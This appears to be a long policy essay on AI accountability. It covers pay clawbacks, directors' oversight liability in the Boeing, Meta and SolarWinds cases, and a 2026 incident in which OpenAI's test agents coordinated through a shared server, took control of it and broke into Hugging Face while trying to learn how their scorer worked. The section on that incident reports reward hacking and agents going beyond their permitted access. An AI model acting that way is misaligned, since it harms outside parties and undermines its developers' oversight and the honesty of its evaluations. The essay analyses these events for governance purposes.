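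Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. He had resigned the month before because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. He said the units he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published 2023 company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested units. Within days OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their units whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to disparage the company, except where the promise was mutual, and later gave them the same access to share sales as current staff.

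In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish criticism about risks by interfering with vested pay. The following month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

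If Altman was right that OpenAI never cancelled any units, the threat alone was enough to get people to sign. The episode is therefore fairly good evidence that employees of an AI developer will change their behaviour to protect their equity. But a departing employee loses very little by keeping quiet, and an executive might need a stronger threat to give up a profitable launch. The episode also suggests how a company could misuse a safety clawback. Under a reputational-harm clause like Wells Fargo's, an AI developer could cancel the shares of a researcher who published its failed safety tests.

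### Designing a safety-triggered clause

No AI developer appears to have published terms that cancel or recover pay after a safety failure, and detailed proposals are hard to find. Sharma (2026) comes close to offering one in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. He wants boards to decide in advance who can pause a release, how the company would pay for the delay, and what happens to managers who go ahead anyway. The "clear consequences for unauthorized overrides" he asks for could include loss of pay.

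Microsoft offers a partial precedent. After hackers broke into its email systems, the company announced in 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller bonus that year and received $5.2m instead of $10.7m. His total pay still rose to $79m, mostly in shares.

The trigger is the hardest part of a safety clause to write. If executives lost pay whenever a model did serious harm, a careful executive could lose a large sum through bad luck, and proving the harm might take years. If they lost it whenever the company reported an incident to the authorities, they would have a reason not to report. A better trigger would be knowingly overriding or concealing a safety finding. Sharma proposes that anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before release, which would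 make the breach easier to prove. But this trigger would not have covered OpenAI's sycophantic update, because there was no formal finding to override. The clause would also have to count failing to run a required test as a breach, or executives could protect their pay by testing less.

Deciding which staff to cover is also difficult. Covering only executive officers could miss research managers who choose the reward signals. Covering all 5,300 Anthropic employees would be too broad, because most have no say over a release and a junior engineer might hide a mistake to protect her shares. It would be more sensible to cover only those who can approve a reward signal or a launch. They have a lot of money at stake. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* values the company's outstanding options and share awards at $232.5bn, an average of almost $44m per employee.

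California law makes it easier to cancel those awards before they vest than to reclaim them afterwards. The state generally prohibits employers from taking back wages already paid, but its Supreme Court held in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009) that a company could cancel restricted shares when an employee resigned before earning them. Anthropic's unvested share awards were worth about $85bn at the $83 offer price when it listed, so a cancellation clause in future awards could put a great deal of money at risk.

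That money becomes harder to take back every quarter. Most of the company's staff awards vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. If they vest evenly, only a quarter of an award is still unvested after three years. Restrictions on selling shares after the listing are no substitute, because they delay sales without letting the company cancel the shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that they last up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders, and that other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. The co-founders had already sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, for about $1.96bn before fees.

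A developer that made its staff wait seven years for their shares, as some British bankers once waited for the last of their bonuses, could lose employees to a rival. Competition has been pushing developers to shorten the wait. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new employees work for six months before any shares vest. Anthropic already penalises staff who join a competitor, but they lose only a special class of voting stock with no financial value.

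Finally, someone has to decide whether an executive has broken the terms. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs Anthropic's compensation committee and, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, is one of two members of its safety and risk committee. He would understand the facts better than most directors, but he might have to rule on a failure that his own safety committee had missed. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, would be more independent, although it elects most of the directors.

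Even an independent committee needs a reason to act. In 2023 the US Department of Justice began a three-year trial that let companies settling criminal cases reduce their fines by any pay they recovered from wrongdoers. This gave boards a reason to pursue the money, but only in criminal cases, and rewarding a chatbot for flattery is not normally a crime. In other cases, directors who leave an executive's pay alone have little to lose unless shareholders can hold them personally liable.

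## Boeing, Meta and the personal liability of directors

Most large American companies, including Boeing, Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can bring a derivative suit to make directors repay what the company lost through poor supervision. These suits claim that the directors breached their oversight duty, which is to monitor the company's central risks and heed warnings about them.

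### How the oversight duty works

Lawyers also call this the Caremark duty, after a health-care company that paid about $250m following accusations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit under which the directors paid nothing. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about lawbreaking reaches them. He added that a claim that directors had failed in this duty was possibly the hardest in company law for a shareholder to win.

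In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had not reported suspicious transactions, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's reasoning. Shareholders can win by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to create a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings, known as red flags. Either way, shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, so even gross negligence is not enough.

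The bar is this high because most large companies' charters contain an exculpation clause, which Delaware has allowed since 1986. The clause excuses directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but it cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Under *Stone*, a bad-faith failure of oversight counts as disloyalty, so the clause does not cover it. But if shareholders could also sue over careless oversight, they could describe almost any bad decision as careless oversight, and the clause would no longer protect directors.

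In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied stricter scrutiny to how boards oversee "mission critical" risks. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. No board committee dealt with food safety and no procedure required managers to report on it, so the directors never heard about earlier positive tests for listeria. Blue Bell argued that inspectors visited its plants and that managers ran a safety programme. The court held that the board still needed its own way to monitor the risk, and let the suit against the directors proceed.

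In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that oversight suits have since "bloomed like dandelions after a warm spring rain". Most still fail at the first stage. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must normally ask the board to bring it. They can skip this step only if at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must show this with specific facts before they can question any witnesses.

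### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The position of the engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up, so Boeing had added software to push it down. *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (Radin and Glasser, 2021) explains that the software depended on a single faulty sensor and activated too readily.

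Shareholders used their right to inspect company records to find out what Boeing's board had done about safety. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk but concentrated on finance, the full board did not regularly set aside time to discuss safety, and managers raised the subject only when they chose to. The company had no established way to bring employees' safety complaints to the directors. After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, presented it to the directors largely as a public relations problem. The board let the aircraft keep flying and did not open its own inquiry.

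Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed in September 2021. She found that they had probably failed to set up a reporting system for safety and had then ignored the red flag of the first crash. Boeing argued that it dealt constantly with the Federal Aviation Administration, but, as in *Marchand*, this did not show that the board was monitoring anything. Part of her evidence of bad faith came from the directors' publicity. One director had told reporters that the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the aircraft, but the records contradicted him. His inaccurate account of good supervision suggested that the directors knew what they should have done.

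The directors settled within two months for $237.5m, without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid Boeing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021). The settlement also required Boeing to keep the jobs of chief executive and chairman separate, publish a safety report every year, and have an ombudsperson for at least five years to hear concerns from employees who certify aircraft, according to Carrier Management (2021). Boeing also had to add a director with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety and keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, according to Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders.

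### The trial of Meta's directors

The suit against Meta's directors was based on an order the company had already accepted. In 2012 Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over its privacy practices and agreed to restrictions on how it handled users' data. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of about 87 million users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5bn.

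Shareholders alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, his deputy Sheryl Sandberg and nine other directors had ignored red flags that Facebook was violating the 2012 order, according to The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023). They also claimed that the board had agreed to overpay the FTC so that the agency would not hold Zuckerberg personally liable. If so, Facebook spent shareholders' money to remove a deterrent from the person who controlled the company.

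Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, who had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, refused to dismiss the main claims in May 2023. He described "alleged wrongdoing on a truly colossal scale", as quoted in News4Jax's *Delaware judge refuses to dismiss Facebook shareholder suit* (2023). The 2012 order made bad faith easier to infer than in most oversight suits, because the directors could hardly say they did not know what the law required of Facebook in particular.

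The shareholders then obtained more than 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*. The trial, which opened on July 16, 2025, was the first to test a Caremark claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The parties settled on the second morning, before Zuckerberg, Sandberg or the investor Marc Andreessen had testified. The shareholders had sought $8bn from 11 current and former directors and officers but accepted $190m. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the directors' insurance covered the payment. Meta's board also agreed to new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers.

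After seven years of litigation, no judge had decided whether the directors had breached their duty. The timing of their settlement suggests that they wanted to avoid testifying in public. Meta's settlement with the states a year later also meant that Zuckerberg did not have to testify. The prospect of testifying may deter a billionaire more than any damages a court would realistically award, but he can avoid it as long as someone else pays for the settlement.

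### Why directors rarely pay

| | Boeing | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the company | More than $20bn | $5bn, counting only the FTC payment |
| Settlement | $237.5m | $190m |
| Shareholders' legal fees and expenses | Up to $29.7m | About $58m |
| Left for the company | About $208m | About $132m |
| Share of the loss recovered | About 1% | 2.6% |
| Paid by | Insurers | Insurers |

The figure for Meta's legal fees comes from Verus' *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy*. Insurers also paid in the Wells Fargo suit.

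These cases fit a long pattern. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years of American litigation in which outside directors, meaning those who are not also managers, had paid damages or settlements with their own money. In the two best known, Enron's outside directors paid $13m and WorldCom's directors paid nearly $25m. Both companies were insolvent and had too little insurance, and some of the directors were rich enough to be worth pursuing. Klausner and Jason Hegland later examined securities class actions and again found that outside directors hardly ever paid anything themselves.

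Directors are more exposed to personal liability when they have enriched themselves. Tesla's directors agreed in 2023 to return about $735m in cash and shares to settle a suit alleging that they had overpaid themselves. Insurers do not normally cover the return of excessive pay. A director who approves a harmful reward signal usually gains nothing from it except a rise in the value of his shares, so his position is closer to that of Boeing's directors.

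Delaware bars a company from reimbursing directors for a payment they owe to the company itself, since the money would go straight back to them. It does let the company buy insurance for that payment. The policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but the exclusion applies only after a court's final judgment, so both sides have a strong reason to settle an oversight case. Suppose a director has $40m and a 10% chance of losing all of it at trial. His expected loss is $4m if he goes to trial, and nothing if the insurers pay for a settlement. The shareholders' lawyers also prefer an insured settlement, because a finding of bad faith could leave them trying to collect billions from directors who don't have the money, though Zuckerberg was an exception and could have paid $8bn himself.

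Insurers could restore some deterrence by charging badly supervised companies more or by requiring improvements. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who interviewed people across the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. Even if insurers did charge more, the company would pay the higher premium, not the directors.

Delaware weakened the threat further in March 2025, when its legislature narrowed the internal records that shareholders can inspect before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and the papers directors receive for meetings. Shareholders can get emails only in limited circumstances. This seriously hinders oversight suits, in which shareholders must describe what directors knew before they can demand evidence. The Meta shareholders had obtained nearly 34,000 pages through inspection, after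 a separate trial over access. The amendments also make it easier for directors and controlling shareholders to protect deals in which they have a personal interest, but leave the oversight duty unchanged.

A company can also reincorporate outside Delaware. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit. At Anthropic's offer price, which values the company at $1.1 trillion, a 3% stake would cost $33bn.

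### Whether a company must have broken the law

Choosing what to reward in training is normally a lawful business decision, so directors' liability for it depends largely on whether the oversight duty covers lawful risks. The best guide is the SolarWinds suit, which prompted Glasscock's remark about dandelions. SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which affected up to 18,000 customers, and the company's shares lost almost 40% of their value. One of the company's passwords was "solarwinds123". The full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the hack was discovered, and a committee had heard only one briefing on it, in February 2019.

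Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company but dismissed the suit. The committee's briefing showed that the board had at least a minimal reporting system, and no warning that reached the directors was alarming enough to suggest bad faith. SolarWinds itself had broken no law. The shareholders cited cybersecurity guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the New York Stock Exchange, but he found that neither imposed binding rules on how to manage the risk. He wrote that oversight claims had succeeded only when they involved a violation of law, and that no Delaware court had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. He allowed that an extreme case might succeed.

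The distinction is sensible. Directors may decide how much commercial risk a company takes, and a judge who already knows the outcome is badly placed to second-guess them. But directors may not decide whether the company obeys the law, so knowingly letting it break the law is bad faith even if the company profits.

The earlier cases mostly fit Glasscock's account, since food and aircraft safety are heavily regulated and Meta was under an FTC order. But this may partly reflect which suits shareholders choose to bring, because a government penalty gives them a large loss to recover and an official investigation to cite. In *Marchand* and *Boeing*, the lack of board supervision in a regulated field also mattered more than proof of a particular violation. Shareholders suing an AI developer would have one advantage over those who sued SolarWinds, because SolarWinds was the victim of a crime, whereas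 a model that flatters users does so because of the developer's own training choices.

New AI laws would therefore widen directors' exposure, though how far depends on what the laws require. A statute that obliged developers to test for sycophancy before a launch would turn a commercial judgment into a legal duty, and directors who knowingly let the company skip the test would risk personal liability. Laws such as California's SB 53, which require developers to report serious incidents, expose directors mainly when the company conceals one. A company could reward flattery and still comply by reporting the consequences on time. A derivative suit recovers the company's losses, so the breach must also have cost the company money, and few lawyers would take a case over a small fine.

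In a derivative suit filed in a California federal court in November 2026, shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, allege that the board ignored red flags that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints. Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, reports that they blame this for a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric information. The suit concerns the data Alphabet used, not what it rewarded its models for. As usual, the shareholders' claims rest on existing laws, but they may struggle to prove bad faith over copyright if directors relied on legal advice that such training was permissible.

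### How AI developers' boards differ

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, Delaware companies whose charters name a public purpose. Directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Under the statute, however, they owe no duty to users or anyone else merely because that person has an interest in the public purpose. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2m, whichever is less. For Anthropic, that would have been about 24,000 shares at the offer price. The law also presumes that directors without a conflict of interest acted in good faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. The public purpose therefore lets directors reject a profitable but harmful reward signal, but gives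 them very little legal reason to fear approving one.

The oversight duty applies to these companies too. Founder control of the votes, as at Anthropic, usually weakens supervision because other shareholders cannot vote directors out, but it can help those shareholders sue. They may sue without first asking the board to do so if half the directors depend too heavily on a founder who faces liability. At Anthropic, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, so a court would be less likely to call them dependent. The trust is meant to make the board more independent, and could therefore make it harder for shareholders to sue.

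OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 under terms it negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business and the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is a stronger obligation than the general balancing rule. Enforcement will probably depend on the attorneys general, because OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly and its large investors have commercial reasons to avoid suing its board.

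### A safety committee under the test

The fictional developer paid $2bn after its head of products gave more weight to users' approval. Suppose it is incorporated in Delaware and has a safety committee that meets quarterly. Whether shareholders could make the directors repay the $2bn would depend mainly on what the directors knew.

| What reached the board | Closest case | Likely ruling on a motion to dismiss |
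|---|---|---|
| No safety reports, because the committee existed only on paper | Blue Bell, Boeing | The suit may proceed, though both companies worked in regulated fields |
| Regular safety reports that never mentioned flattery | SolarWinds | The court dismisses it |
| A failed sycophancy test, after which the committee ordered a prompt correction | Walgreens | The court dismisses it |
| A failed test, after which the committee approved a lawful launch | None | The court probably dismisses it as a business decision |
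| Advice that the launch would break a statute, which the committee ignored | Meta | The suit may proceed |

In the Walgreens case, a whistleblower complained about how the pharmacy chain dispensed insulin pens. Within months Walgreens changed its software so that pharmacists could dispense pens individually, and the board's audit committee received regular updates. Shareholders thought the response too slow and too weak, but the Delaware Court of Chancery held that they had not shown bad faith. In another suit, over the marketing of the drug Korlym, the shareholders' own complaint described the board as "well-informed", which defeated their claim that it had no reporting system. The court also found no adequate allegation that the directors knew of illegal marketing.

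OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 probably belongs in the row on regular reports, because nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy before the launch, and a director cannot consciously ignore a problem they have never heard of.

The head of products has less protection than the directors. In a 2023 suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's, Laster held that officers also have an oversight duty, generally limited to the area they manage. A charter can shield officers from damages for carelessness only in suits that shareholders bring on their own behalf, so it would not protect her in a derivative suit. But an impartial board would still decide whether the company should sue her, and it might not want a public trial about the company's product.

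### Better monitoring or better minutes

The strongest argument that the duty improves monitoring is that a board can protect itself through useful measures, such as giving a committee responsibility for safety, requiring managers to report to it, and correcting problems promptly. These measures cost little compared with a crash or a scandal. According to PPC Land, Meta acknowledged in the settlement papers that the suit was a significant factor in its appointment of several new independent directors since 2018. That is some evidence of a real effect, although settling parties have a reason to describe the benefits generously when they ask a judge to approve the deal.

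The argument that directors' liability produces paperwork starts with SolarWinds, which defeated its shareholders' lawsuit with very little monitoring in place. After the Boeing ruling, the lawyers Radin and Glasser advised boards to oversee product safety and to keep "documentation demonstrating this oversight". Since the 2025 amendments, minutes and board papers are most of what a suspicious shareholder will see, so directors have even more reason to care how they read. Once a basic system exists, directors may be safer if few alarming reports reach them, because a committee that asks for sycophancy results every month will eventually receive a bad one and have to act on it.

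A proposed settlement at Alphabet in 2025 shows how reforms can fail to address the fault that prompted them. Shareholders had accused the directors of allowing years of anticompetitive conduct, and Alphabet offered to spend $500m on compliance over ten years and create a board committee for risk. The $500m covered total spending rather than an increase, so Judge Rita Lin, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), asked how much the company would have spent anyway. Alphabet replied in *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that it could not answer precisely because it did not track all such spending centrally.

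Lin also asked how a committee that reported red flags to the board would help, when the shareholders alleged that the board had already been told of red flags and had ignored them. The shareholders' lawyers replied in the *Response to June 18 Court Order (ECF No. 90) Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that direct and regular oversight would help directors engage with future warnings. That is plausible if the directors were inattentive, but such oversight would do little if, as the complaint alleged, they deferred to the insiders who controlled them.

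Boeing's later record is also discouraging. In January 2024, about two years after a judge approved the settlement, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the four bolts that held it in place. The next month, experts convened by the Federal Aviation Administration reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. By then Boeing had a board committee for aircraft safety and the reforms that its shareholders had won. One accident doesn't prove that these changes achieved nothing, and Boeing might have been less safe without them, but the board's new structure had not ensured that factory workers recorded their work or put the bolts back.

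## OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face and the lawsuits of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and data. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. The known damage was modest, but similar faults in a more capable system could do far more harm. Lawsuits for damages deal badly with this combination of small known harm and large potential harm.

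### What the agents were doing

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In the test, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden code, called the flag. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it did not plan to release. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone.

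Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave each other messages on a shared server that supplied them with software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

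Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer, the program that marks the answers, would check how they had obtained the flag. They broke into Hugging Face to look for other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that this, rather than stealing answers, seemed to be the agents' main motive. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

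Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. The earlier training incidents and the company's response were outside their scope. Their finding about motive also depends on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain a model's actions.

### Who knew and when

OpenAI also published a technical report, which provides most of these dates.

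| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| July 5–7 | After the shared server fails, OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of it, repairs it and resumes testing |
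| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 19–20 | An alert about its own systems leads OpenAI to the agents; it informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in public |

OpenAI discovered its responsibility partly by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

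When the server failed in July, the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had connected it to ExploitGym in June. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

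### A failure of rewards and of containment

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to what it had rewarded. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the attack. The evidence on impossible tasks is stronger, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

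Impossible tasks encourage cheating. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a passing answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. On a task with no honest solution, an agent that stops gets 0, while one that cheats successfully one time in twenty averages 0.05. Training therefore favours cheating even though it rarely works. Awarding 0.2 for correctly reporting a broken task would make reporting score higher than cheating. But if the developer also gave 0.2 for stopping on a hard task that an agent could solve honestly one time in ten, the agent would learn to give up, because trying would average only 0.1. The developer therefore has to know which tasks are broken, and OpenAI didn't always. In May it had unintentionally given an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files the agent could not open.

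The July run was a test, not training, so its scores did not necessarily teach the agents anything. Better containment could have stopped them regardless of what they had learned earlier. OpenAI had a system to monitor models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions) as of security.

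That seems a fair division of the causes, but the containment failures would have been easier to prevent. Reward hacking is common, and nobody knows how to eliminate it. But OpenAI already had the monitor and could have stopped the run on June 27. A court would also find it easier to judge the decision not to stop the run than the design of a training score. So liability for incidents like this one would probably improve monitoring first and reward design only indirectly.

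OpenAI announced on August 26 that it was changing its rewards by expanding the use of graders that give credit for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. No one had yet sued over the incident, although the company had reason to expect lawsuits. It had already paused some training.

### Three suits and a federal inquiry

| Action | Legal basis | Remedy sought | OpenAI's answer | Latest known position |
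|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, September 29 | Unfair competition, based on California's anti-hacking law | Order against unauthorised access and unsafe practices | "Completely without merit" | No ruling reported by mid-November |
| Four non-profits, November 12 | Unfair competition, including public nuisance | Freeze on development of the most advanced models | No immediate comment | No ruling reported by mid-November |
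| California's attorney general, November 16 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Safeguards, surrender of profits, civil penalties | The state is singling out one company for an industry-wide problem | No ruling reported by mid-November |
| Federal Trade Commission | Federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices | None yet | No immediate comment | Subpoenas in October |

Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue OpenAI. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Tyler Whitmer, founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), decided that someone should. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff base a claim on a business's breach of another law, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST, which does not claim to have been hacked, alleges that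 it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Precedent supports this argument. In a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court accepted diverted resources as a sufficient loss, as long as they are separate from the cost of the lawsuit itself.

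LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to do so. OpenAI might answer that its agents acted on their own. But Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The section leaves other defences intact, including those based on causation and foreseeability, and it does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The warnings of May and June help LASST on that point, although OpenAI says it did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20.

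The four non-profits, which include Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the non-profits call five practices unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build systems that match or exceed human intelligence. The non-profits allege that the companies cannot control what they are building, and the case relies heavily on executives' own warnings. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. A judge may hesitate to halt an industry based on a general unfair competition law. The suit could also lead executives to say less about the dangers they see.

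California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a firmer position because the state need not show that it lost money. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants the court to require monitoring and secure test environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). An OpenAI spokesman told CBS News that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that the company had made an extensive effort to address it (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

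The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents against the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who read a misleading promise, each defendant would owe $2.5bn. The claim about OpenAI's statements could therefore cost far more than the claim about its testing, as happened to Meta in New Mexico. The demand for profits may be hard to apply to a research model that OpenAI never sold.

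The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he wouldn't ask what to do about the tool. In October the FTC demanded documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing from OpenAI and Anthropic (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5bn in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken such an order.

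Other states are asking courts for similar control over development. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states that sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users also want limits on self-improving models.

### Weil's remedy for risks no company could pay for

None of these actions would make OpenAI compensate Hugging Face. Even if Hugging Face had sued and won, ordinary damages would have covered only its actual losses, such as the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems. They would not have reflected the risk that agents behaving the same way could have shut down a hospital network or a power grid. If such a catastrophe did occur, the judgment-proof problem would arise again, because the developer could pay only a fraction of the damages.

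In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil, the law professor who favours liability over approval rules, argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that developers are strictly liable. He would add punitive damages in cases of ordinary harm to charge the developer for also risking an uninsurable harm, meaning one so large that no court could enforce a full award. These damages would be greatest where the precautions that prevent the smaller accident would also reduce the chance of the catastrophe.

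Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's careless testing carries a 10% chance each year of an accident that costs outsiders $20m, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of a $2tn catastrophe. The expected annual harm is $2m from the accident and $100m from the catastrophe. Better monitoring would prevent both for $30m a year. If we ignore whatever the developer could pay after a catastrophe, its decision whether to buy that monitoring depends on what it would owe after the accident.

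| Rule or circumstance | Payment after the accident | Expected cost per year | Buys the monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $20m | $2m | No |
| Weil's punitive damages added | $1.02bn | $102m | Yes |
| Punitive damages limited to nine times the loss | $200m | $20m | No |
| Court puts the catastrophe at 1 in 200,000 | $120m | $12m | No |
| Weil's damages, but the developer has only $250m | $250m | $25m | No |

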